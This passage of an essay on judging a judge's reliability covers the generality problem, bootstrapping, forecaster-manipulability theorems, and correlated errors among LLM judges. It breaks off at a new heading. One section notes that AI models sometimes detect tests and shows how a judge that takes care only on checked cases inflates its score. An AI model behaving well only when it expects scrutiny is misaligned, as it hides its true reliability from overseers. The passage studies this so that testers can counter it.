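*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief that there is a maple nearby comes from a single chain of events in her eyes and brain. That chain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a *type* of process can have one, and this chain belongs to many types, such as seeing, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which here is a pane of glass. People are usually bad at identifying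 trees behind solid obstructions. The *generality problem* is to decide which type's success rate matters. It resembles the problem of choosing a reference class, except that it concerns ways of reaching a verdict.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle, give plausible results, and rely on the reliability of the process rather than on some other standard, such as good evidence. Choosing the type case by case is not enough. They compare it to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but deciding what is suitable only after seeing which horse won.

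Everyday descriptions of how a judge decides are too broad to solve the problem. A hasty glance, for example, is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Very narrow descriptions fail too. Suppose Smith and Jones both identify an elm from the notches on a leaf. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and believes on numerological grounds that nine is the number for elms. If only elms have such leaves, both processes are perfectly reliable when described this narrowly, and a test using only these leaves would not distinguish Smith from Jones. A principal could discover the difference by asking Jones how he identifies elms or by showing him an oak.

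### Statistical and psychological answers

The philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical answer in 2004. Suppose a hospital has checked 1,000 of a doctor's X-ray readings.

| Readings | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 850 of 1,000 | 85% |
| With an earlier X-ray for comparison | 475 of 500 | 95% |
| With an earlier X-ray, on a Wednesday | 95 of 100 | 95% |

The doctor has just read another X-ray on a Wednesday, with an earlier one for comparison. As Kampa explains in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Beebe first limits the candidates to processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in the same kind of mind. He then chooses the broadest type that includes the new case and whose success rate would not change if we divided it further. Having an earlier X-ray affects the success rate and the day of the week doesn't, so the right figure is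 95%, from the 500 readings. Beebe's requirement is much like Salmon's demand for a perfectly uniform reference class.

Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, found a serious flaw in Beebe's rule. We can always divide the 500 readings into the 475 that were right and the 25 that were wrong. This division changes the success rate to 100% in one group and 0% in the other, so under the rule, every true belief comes from a process that is always right and every false one from a process that is always wrong. Kampa offers a repaired rule, which Tolly (2019) argues against in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

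A hospital can avoid the trivial division by using only features that it recorded before it knew whether the reading was right. This only partly solves the problem, because a hospital that recorded the exact minute of each reading could still use it to put every reading in a separate class.

Psychological answers start from how minds work or how people describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Jack Lyons's proposal to define a process by the complete procedure the mind follows and the conditions that affect it, such as lighting and attention. Olsson's *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011) relies instead on how people naturally classify things. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people shown a chair tend to call it a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". In one of her studies, at least 530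 of 540 answers used the middle-level word. Olsson predicted that people would also agree on how to describe the way someone formed a belief, and therefore on whether that way was reliable.

Jönsson (2013) tested this idea in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence*. In two experiments, people tended to choose the same middle-level descriptions for ways of forming beliefs. In a third, people's ratings of the reliability of these processes correlated very strongly with their judgments of whether the beliefs were justified.

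These results are good evidence about what people mean by "justified", but they don't help the hospital much. Most people would probably say that the doctor "looked at the X-ray", which has a success rate of 85%, although the hospital has good reason to expect 95%. Lyons's definition is closer to what a principal needs, but nobody can write down the complete procedure a doctor follows. The statistical approach is more useful for predicting whether a verdict is right, and psychology mainly helps by suggesting which features to record.

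### Certifying a judge by its own verdicts

A theory that asks only for reliable processes seems to make it too easy to certify a judge. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described Roxanne, a driver who believes her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. Her reasoning is as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right this time.
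4. The same has happened on many other days, so the gauge is reliable.

If the gauge is reliable, then every step of Roxanne's reasoning uses a reliable process, since she reads the dial correctly and her deduction and induction are sound. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. Vogel and most other philosophers think she clearly isn't justified, and they call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*.

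One diagnosis is that Roxanne's investigation could never have counted against the gauge. A gauge stuck on "full" would have earned the same perfect record. Another, which the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg calls *epistemic feedback*, is that her intermediate conclusions support the gauge's reliability more strongly than the evidence she drew them from. For example, suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the gauge always works and a 50% probability that it shows "full" or "half full" at random, and thinks the tank is equally likely to be in either state. Ten readings alone leave the probability that the gauge works at 50%, because both kinds of gauge produce such readings equally often. If she also knew that all ten readings matched the tank, the probability would rise to 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. Roxanne arrives at this higher figure even though she has only the readings.

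Stewart Cohen pointed out in 2002 that the problem affects any theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can justify beliefs before we have reason to think the source reliable. But if we must have that reason first, we may have no justified beliefs at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports William Alston's argument that nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without using perception.

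Most principals are in an easier position than that, because they can check the judge independently, as Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. A company that tests an LLM judge against an answer key written by the same model is bootstrapping, and the score measures at most the model's consistency. Milder versions are easier to miss, such as when a hospital checks a diagnostic AI against final diagnoses made by doctors who had already seen the AI's answer.

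### Judging AI by what humans find hard

Most users don't know how an AI model works, so they may assume it works like a person. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) tested whether people expect what is hard for humans to be hard for AI too.

This assumption works well for judging humans. In the simplest version of item response theory (with discrimination 1), an average person fails a problem two units easier than average 12% of the time, while someone two standard deviations better fails it 2% of the time. A failure on that problem therefore multiplies the odds that the person is the average one by 6.6. On a problem three units harder than average, the two fail 95% and 73% of the time, so a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

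Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the humans, and its success was unrelated to how hard humans found the problem. Other participants then predicted how either a random person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911) would do. They expected both to do worse on problems that humans find harder, but their predictions fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32, against −0.65 for a person). They lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

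In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The success rates were:

| Problems | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for humans | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for humans | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose whether humans or AI would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was humans for the easy ones and AI for the hard ones, with an expected 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for choosing AI for everything. Of the 59 participants who saw a human-like AI with a name and a typing effect, 34% chose AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% of the 58 who saw the same AI presented as a "black box". The groups were small and the mistake reduced expected successes only slightly, but the result suggests that a wrong account of how a judge works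 can lead to worse decisions than no account.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, gave a useless answer. Some saw understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give. The strange mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Of the people who saw strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey (about 6 and 15 people), so the evidence on actual use is weak.

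ChatGPT 3.5 is very old, and Dreyfuss and Raux warn that its results do not describe the best models even at the time they wrote. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with current models, which would solve nearly all of these school problems. People may well still judge AI by human standards, but those standards may have become better guides. In OpenAI's figures for its own agents, success was lower on tasks that would take a person longer, so such tasks do seem to be harder for AI. But success varied much more between kinds of task than between short and long ones.

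### When an AI counts as an authority

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when a user should accept an AI's answer over human judgment. Lange adopts a definition of an authority as someone or something that is in a much better position than the user to know about a subject, that can help the user learn about it, and that the user correctly recognises as such. Lange argues that an AI can meet these conditions even if it has no beliefs or intentions.

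Some philosophers think that a recognised authority's verdict should replace your own reasons entirely. Their *track-record argument* is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgment can only make you less accurate. But mixing it in lowers your accuracy only if you give it too much weight. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, with independent errors, on yes-or-no cases where both answers are equally likely beforehand. The rule for weighting votes implies that the doctor should always side with the AI. But the AI's answer is 95% likely to be right when the doctor's own opinion agrees with it, and only 79% likely when it doesn't. A doctor who ignored their own opinion would be right just as often, but would not know which cases to check again.

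Lange also rejects complete replacement, partly because AI systems can seem infallible and give few signs when they are wrong. On Lange's alternative, the user defers to an AI authority by default but withholds or reconsiders that trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
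- The user has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider.

This advice is sensible, but following it requires some knowledge of how the AI decides. A doctor can't tell whether an AI overlooked the patient's recent fall without knowing what information it used. The advice also leaves open how broadly to define the validated area, which is the reference class problem again. Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify as authorities, because an authority needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and ways for users to notice when trust is no longer warranted. AI has become much more accurate since Lange wrote, but accuracy doesn't satisfy the other two requirements.

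### The case for doing without an explanation

Critics of this view object that anyone can invent an explanation for a judge's success or failure once the results are known. A company could attribute its legal adviser's right answers to careful attention to precedent and the wrong ones to too much attention to it. Conee and Feldman make a similar complaint about a philosopher who changes the weights of several criteria from case to case so that the theory gives the right answer. An explanation deserves trust only if it predicts where the judge will do badly before anyone knows the results. Checking those predictions requires more cases with known answers, so the explanation depends on testing too.

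Critics also point out that we often know a process is reliable without knowing much about it. In a later example from Goldman, who had raised the generality problem himself, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. Henry can't describe exactly how she grips the ball or picks her angle, but he can reasonably conclude that she has a fairly reliable way of shooting. Lange likewise accepts that trust in an AI may depend on the reliability of its outputs and need not require transparency.

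This seems right, so a principal can manage with much less than a full explanation. But Henry also sees that Geraldine uses roughly the same technique each time. If she hurt her wrist, he would have good reason to doubt the 80% even before she missed a shot. The principal needs some reason to think that the process behind the new verdict is the same one that produced the record. This can be easier with AI than with people, because a company can keep using the exact version it tested. That version may still handle an unfamiliar kind of case in a way that none of the test cases revealed.

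## The view that a judge can earn a good record without knowledge

A judge usually gains something by looking reliable, such as fees, reputation or continued use. A judge who knows how the principal will test it may therefore try to pass the test instead of trying to be right. Economists have studied this mostly for forecasters who give probabilities, and found that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a large class of sensible tests, whatever the outcomes are. On this view, a good record is evidence of knowledge only if an ignorant judge could not have produced it on purpose.

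### The calibration test

The *calibration test* checks whether a forecaster's probabilities match how often it rains over many days. For example, it should rain on about 25% of the days with a 25% forecast. The test requires no knowledge of meteorology, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass it in the long run.

Real forecasters sometimes fail badly. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes figures from Philip Tetlock's study of pundits' ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

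Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a forecaster who always states the base rate also passes.

A forecaster can pass the calibration test without even knowing how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be almost sure of passing in the long run, on any sequence of wet and dry days. The randomness is essential because an enemy who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The enemy can't do this knowing only the odds of each forecast and not which one will be chosen.

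According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper came out seven years after the first technical report.

### A rule that needs no knowledge

Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a simple version of the forecaster's strategy. The forecaster can only predict a 25% or 75% chance of rain, and passes a coarse test if it rains on at most half of the days with a 25% forecast and at least half of the days with a 75% forecast.

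Suppose the forecaster has said 25% on 20 days, of which 12 were rainy, and 75% on another 20, of which 9 were rainy. The first group has 2 rainy days too many and the second has 1 too few. The forecaster now says 25% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3, favouring the forecast with the smaller error. (If one of the forecasts has no error, the forecaster uses that one.)

If it rains, there is a 1/3 chance that the error of 2 grows by half a day and a 2/3 chance that the error of 1 shrinks by half a day. Weighted by the size of the errors, the expected changes cancel:

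2 × (1/3 × 1/2) − 1 × (2/3 × 1/2) = 0

If it stays dry, both signs reverse and the sum is still zero, so the errors can't grow steadily, whatever the weather. The sum of their squares grows by at most 1/4 a day on average, so after *T* days each error should be no more than about √T/2 days. That is 16 days out of 1,000, or 50 out of 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as a share of all days.

The rule uses only past forecasts and past weather. It does need prompt feedback, which Tetlock's pundits, with their ten-year forecasts, did not have.

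### The minimax argument

Hart's proof for finer forecasts treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who chooses the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%.
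2. On days with a 70% forecast, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the share of rainy ones would be within about 5 points of that range, so the forecast would be wrong by at most 10 points.
3. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply.
4. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 covers games with finitely many strategies in which both players may randomise. If a player has a reply to every opposing strategy that achieves some result on average, the player also has one randomised strategy that achieves it against all of them.
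5. So the forecaster has a single strategy that works whatever the rainmaker does.

Step 4 depends on randomising. It may otherwise look like the fallacy of inferring that someone is the mother of all children because every child has a mother, to use Hart's example. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knew the opponent's strategy could always at least break even on average. A player who knows nothing about it can also break even on average by picking each move at random with probability one third.

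Hart also shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*. Reducing the average error to 10 percentage points takes at most 1,000 days, and reducing it to 5 takes at most 8,000, or about 22 years. The minimax proof shows only that a strategy exists, but others have since constructed explicit ones.

### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

An ignorant forecaster can still pass if the tester also checks calibration on days that follow rain, or on every second day. Foster and Vohra's survey reports that the forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks at once, including every check a computer could carry out.

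Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result well beyond calibration. His theorem has two conditions:

- The test reaches a verdict after a finite number of periods, using the forecasts made and what happened.
- It passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ε, *whatever* the true probabilities are.

For any such test, some randomised strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of events, without any knowledge of what produces them. If true experts pass 95% of the time, someone without that knowledge can too. The proof is again a minimax argument, and it uses the fact that a forecaster who knew nature's strategy would be a true expert and would pass.

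Later work covers tests with no fixed deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, allow the tester to reject at any time, but only based on the data and predictions up to then. An ignorant expert can still pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, lets the tester wait for the whole infinite record. He reaches the same conclusion for every test that uses no forecasts except those actually made and is a *Borel function*. Being Borel is a mild technical condition that any test used in practice should satisfy. Shmaya proves that exceptions exist, but only by using the axiom of choice.

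Keeping the test secret does little to stop a forecaster without knowledge from passing it. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that a test drawn at random from a list of good tests is also a good test, so the theorem still applies. But the forecaster needs to know which tests are on the list and how likely each is to be drawn.

A tester can get around the theorems by demanding a complete theory in advance, with probabilities for every possible future. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test of this kind, and Pomatto explains the idea with swans. The tester uses the expert's theory to find a number *n* such that the theory gives less than a 5% chance to seeing at least *n* white swans in a row and then, eventually, a black one. The tester rejects the theory if that happens. A true expert fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant expert might choose at random among a hundred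 theories, each with its own *n*, but if the first black swan comes after the largest of these numbers, all hundred fail. The tester can't calculate *n* from day-to-day forecasts, because *n* depends on what the expert would say about swans nobody has seen yet.

This simple version rejects no one if a black swan turns up early or never. Stronger versions reject an ignorant expert on many more sequences, but they require a complete theory, which few real experts could write down for, say, inflation.

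### Yes-or-no verdicts and comparative scores

The theorems apply only to tests that pass every "true expert", so they don't show that every good record is worthless. They don't cover a test that requires a fingerprint examiner to get 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, because a true expert in the theorems' sense can fail that kind of test. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is fair is a true expert about the coin, but will call only about half the tosses correctly. An examiner's cases have settled answers, so the principal wants to fail anyone who can't find them. If half the answers are "yes" and they come in random order, someone who guesses has almost no chance of getting 95 right.

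An ignorant forecaster also cannot guarantee a good Brier score. If there really is a 50% chance of rain each day, the best expected score is 0.25, counting only one of the two outcomes. A fixed pass mark is therefore unfair, since 0.20 would fail true experts wherever the weather is that unpredictable. Comparing two forecasters on the same days avoids this problem. The theorems concern only a single forecaster, so they do not rule out such a comparison.

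### Comparing experts

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts is informed, a simple test based on their reputations can identify the informed one to any desired precision within a fixed time. The tester needs no prior knowledge of the subject.

To see why a rival makes such a difference, suppose a fair coin toss each morning sets the day's chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. An outsider who says 50% every day is correct given what outsiders can know, so no test of that forecaster alone could fairly reject the forecasts. Now suppose an informed expert says 90% or 10% each day, and on 18 of 20 days gives the 90% chance to what actually happens. Those 20 days of weather are nearly 1,600 times as likely under the expert's forecasts as under the outsider's.

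Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a different comparison called *cross-calibration*. They take all the periods in which one expert gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the two keep disagreeing this way, at least one must fail. A true expert passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. When a true expert is present, a false one fails for all but a "small" set of possible true probabilities.

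"Small" is a topological term here and does not mean improbable. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) uses a similar notion for its result and acknowledges that it doesn't give the odds of catching an ignorant expert.

A stricter version of cross-calibration almost always prevents two false experts from both passing when nobody is informed, but it fails some true experts. The experts must also forecast independently. Two false experts who secretly shared their random numbers would never disagree, so the ordinary version would be no harder for them than the calibration test. A false expert who saw the true expert's forecast first could copy it.

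Competition can also distort forecasts. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOMAC* that weaker forecasters often win competitions by chance, and that winner-take-all prizes encourage people to misreport what they believe. Suppose eleven forecasters all think an event is 70% likely, and the best score on this question wins a prize. If they all say 70%, each has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. If one says 100% while the others say 70%, that forecaster has a 70% chance of winning, even though their expected Brier score worsens from 0.42 to 0.60 (counting both outcomes). Paying each forecaster according to their own score would remove this incentive.

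### Restricting the theories

The manipulability theorems assume that a test passes true experts whatever the true probabilities are. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) drops this assumption and lets the tester rule out some theories in advance.

He first shows how an expert who is free to propose any theory can pass a test without knowledge. Suppose the expert passes if their theory gives the actual weather over ten days a higher probability than a benchmark that treats each day as a fair coin toss. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant expert picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This theory beats the benchmark unless the excluded sequence occurs, so the expert passes 99.9% of the time.

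Now suppose the tester accepts only theories on which every day has the same chance of rain, independently of other days. This rules out the absurd theory. Pomatto's tests compare the expert with an imaginary Bayesian who starts with a prior over the permitted theories, here a uniform prior over the chance of rain. If it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, an expert who said 70% at the start gave the observed sequence of wet and dry days about 9 times the probability the Bayesian did, and passes. An expert who said 50% gave it less than 1/400 of the Bayesian's probability, and fails. An expert who picked a number at random would have about a one in five chance of passing, and only about a 3% chance if it rained on 7,000 of 10,000 days.

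Pomatto proves that effective testing is possible exactly when some prior leads the Bayesian to forecasts far from those of every permitted theory. But as Olszewski and Sandroni had already objected, a tester who knew the weather followed such a simple pattern could learn the chance of rain from the data alone. In the example, the expert is useful mainly in the first few months.

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, turns this objection into part of a test. The tester starts with a prior of their own, updates it as data arrive, and makes a forecast each day. The expert passes if two conditions hold:

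- The expert's forecasts eventually give the record a higher probability than the tester's do.
- The expert's forecasts do not approach the tester's too quickly. (The squared differences between them must add up to infinity.)

Without the second condition, the expert could easily cheat. If the tester gives a 50% chance of rain on the first day, the expert gives 60%, and it rains, the expert leads by a factor of 1.2. The expert could then keep that lead by copying the tester's forecasts from then on.

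A true expert fails Stewart's test only if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help, in which case the tester hardly needs an expert. A false expert has no chance of passing according to the tester's prior, so that guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. Both results concern an infinite record, so a real principal can only approximate the test.

### Paying for results

A principal may not need to know whether an expert is informed, as long as the principal benefits from the expert's advice. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski design contracts on this basis.

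Suppose a farm irrigates on a fixed timetable and is considering hiring a forecaster who could earn $100 a week elsewhere. The contract lets the forecaster choose a grace period during which the farm can't dismiss them. After that, the farm keeps the forecaster only while the average gain compared with the fixed timetable exceeds $100 a week. The farm pays $100 a week plus a small share of any gain above that, which gives an informed forecaster a reason to be honest.

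This arrangement is nearly ideal if both sides care only about long-run averages. A farm with an informed forecaster does almost as well as if it knew the forecaster was honest, and a farm with an ignorant one does no worse than it would under its old timetable.

The weakness is the grace period, during which an ignorant forecaster can cost the farm money. These losses don't affect an average over infinitely many periods, but they matter to a farm that values this year's income more than later income. Olszewski and Peski prove that for any fixed discount rate, no set of contracts comes arbitrarily close to the ideal. Suitable contracts exist again when both sides are patient enough, but only if the farm can rehire a forecaster it has dismissed.

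The farm must also be able to calculate what its old timetable would have earned. It can do this because it has a record of how much rain fell, but an editor has no such record for rejected papers.

### Calibeating

A principal who already has forecasts can separate the part of a good score that anyone could produce from the part that takes expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the fact that a Brier score is the sum of two parts:

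Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The *refinement score* measures how mixed those groups of days are, and is zero if each group is all wet or all dry. Lower is better for both. Suppose it rains on odd days only:

| Forecaster | Odd days | Even days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
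|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

B passes the calibration test with useless forecasts, while C, who knows exactly when it will rain, fails it by being too cautious. The Brier score correctly ranks C above B.

C's fault is also easy to repair. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster said the same thing. After a few days, C's 75% becomes 100% and C's 25% becomes 0%. They prove that, in the long run, this correction, which they call *calibeating*, lowers any forecaster's Brier score by at least the calibration score, however the weather behaves. So a principal with enough feedback can supply the calibration and needs the expert only to sort the days into groups that differ in how often it rains.

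The correction works only if the forecaster repeats each forecast often. Someone who said 50.01% on Monday, 50.02% on Tuesday and so on would put every day in a group of its own and get a perfect refinement score without knowing anything. Such small changes barely affect the Brier score, so it is the safer measure for choosing between experts.

Foster and Hart ask in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) whether these guarantees depend on the Brier score. Forecasts that are calibrated in the usual sense are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. But forecasts that calibeat under the Brier score can fail to do so under another rule, as Foster and Hart show with an example. The simple correction still works for every proper rule that changes smoothly enough with the forecast.

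They also show that calibration is useful even though it doesn't prove expertise, because people who act on calibrated forecasts would not have done better in the long run by consistently treating "70%" as some other number.

### Judges that behave well only when tested

More simply, a record can mislead when a capable judge takes care only with verdicts it expects someone to check. A fingerprint examiner who recognises a pair of prints as a test may spend longer on it than on ordinary casework. AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

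Suppose a judge is right in 98% of the cases it takes for tests and 80% of the others. If it recognises half of the tests, its test score will be 89%, but only 80% of its ordinary verdicts will be right. More tests of the same kind would only make the 89% estimate more precise.

Secrecy is effective against a judge that would save its effort for the cases that will be checked, though it does little to stop an ignorant forecaster. The principal can wait until the judge has given its verdicts on ordinary cases and then choose at random which ones to check, so the judge can't know in advance which cases those will be. But it can still be careless with the kinds of case it knows are too expensive or too difficult for anyone to check.

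## Do judges make the same mistakes?

Agreement between judges is evidence of accuracy only if they don't make too many of the same mistakes. Suppose two equally good judges give the same yes-or-no verdict in 82% of cases. If their errors are independent and they beat chance, each is right 90% of the time. But two judges who are each right only 70% of the time would also agree in 82% of cases if their errors had a correlation of 0.57. (The correlation is 0 if one judge's errors carry no information about the other's, and 1 if both err on exactly the same cases.) The principal can't tell which pair it has by looking only at their verdicts.

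### Jurors who share their evidence

A lying witness or an accident can mislead a whole jury. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, and most will draw the same wrong conclusion.

Such accidents break Condorcet's independence assumption. Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty and that ten jurors have voted to acquit. We would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the ten votes would not change our prediction of the eleventh.

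Dietrich and List assume instead that votes are independent given the *evidence*. In their model, a juror is competent if they are more likely than not to vote as an ideal observer of that evidence would. If the jurors are competent, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to match the ideal observer's verdict, but that verdict is wrong when the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is correct therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

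For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. One juror's vote is right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of trials, because a juror who misreads misleading evidence is right by accident. The majority is right this often:

| Jurors | Shared evidence | Independent votes, each 66% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 9 | 82% | 84% |
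| 101 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Sharing evidence reduces a small jury's accuracy only slightly, but it sets a firm limit on how accurate a large jury can be. The same limit applies to unanimous verdicts. If half of all defendants are guilty, a unanimous "guilty" from an enormous jury makes guilt only 90% likely in this example. A court that convicts only when guilt is more than 95% likely could never convict on that vote alone. Adding jurors wouldn't help, so the court would need more evidence, such as another witness or a laboratory test.

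### Easy and difficult problems

Judges may share more than evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that even bad weather could correlate economic advisers' errors by giving them all headaches.

Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that voters are independent only once the whole *problem* is fixed, meaning the right answer and everything that influences more than one voter. A large group is then no longer guaranteed to do well, even if each voter is right more often than not on average across problems.

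Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each adviser is right on 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the difficult ones. A single adviser is right on 74% of all problems. A majority of 101 advisers is right on about 71%, and a majority of 10,001 on about 51%, because a very large group almost always gets the difficult problems wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that a voter's chance of being right on a problem is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Under this assumption, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy converges to the share of problems that are easy, meaning each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (plus half the share of problems exactly on the borderline). If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, even a huge group is right only about 80%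 of the time.

This seems a much better account of real panels than Condorcet's. It also suggests that a principal should try to find out in what share of cases the typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. Suppose each of *k* judges has the same error rate *e*, and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. Write 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict, so that each judge's result has variance v = e(1 − e). The share of the panel that is wrong is the average of *k* such results. Its variance is made up of *k* variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

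(kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For *n* independent judges the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of *k* judges has *k* effective votes if r = 0 and one if r = 1. As *k* grows, the number of effective votes, *n*, approaches 1/r, so a correlation of 0.25 limits a panel of any size to at most four effective votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced them. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal numbers on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.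 Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models therefore had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. If two models had this correlation and the average error rate of 32%, each would be wrong in about 59% of the cases that the other got wrong.

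The formula compares variances, so it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. To predict that, Kohli simulated panels in which the models erred independently of one another. Each model kept its own error rates, which could vary with the correct answer and the item's difficulty.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
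| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

Unanimity was also much weaker evidence that a label was correct than it appeared. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

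On MNLI, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average model. A principal without known answers can't tell which model is best, so they should still prefer the panel to a model picked at random.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. Two models from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference either. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

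Models' errors are correlated partly because some items are hard for everyone. To measure this effect, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which left an average correlation of only 0.060. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments suggest that this can be a poor guide to which items are hard for models. Shared difficulty may therefore explain more of the correlation than Kohli's test suggests. Whatever the cause of the correlation, a principal has the same reason to discount the models' agreement.

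### What counts as a mistake

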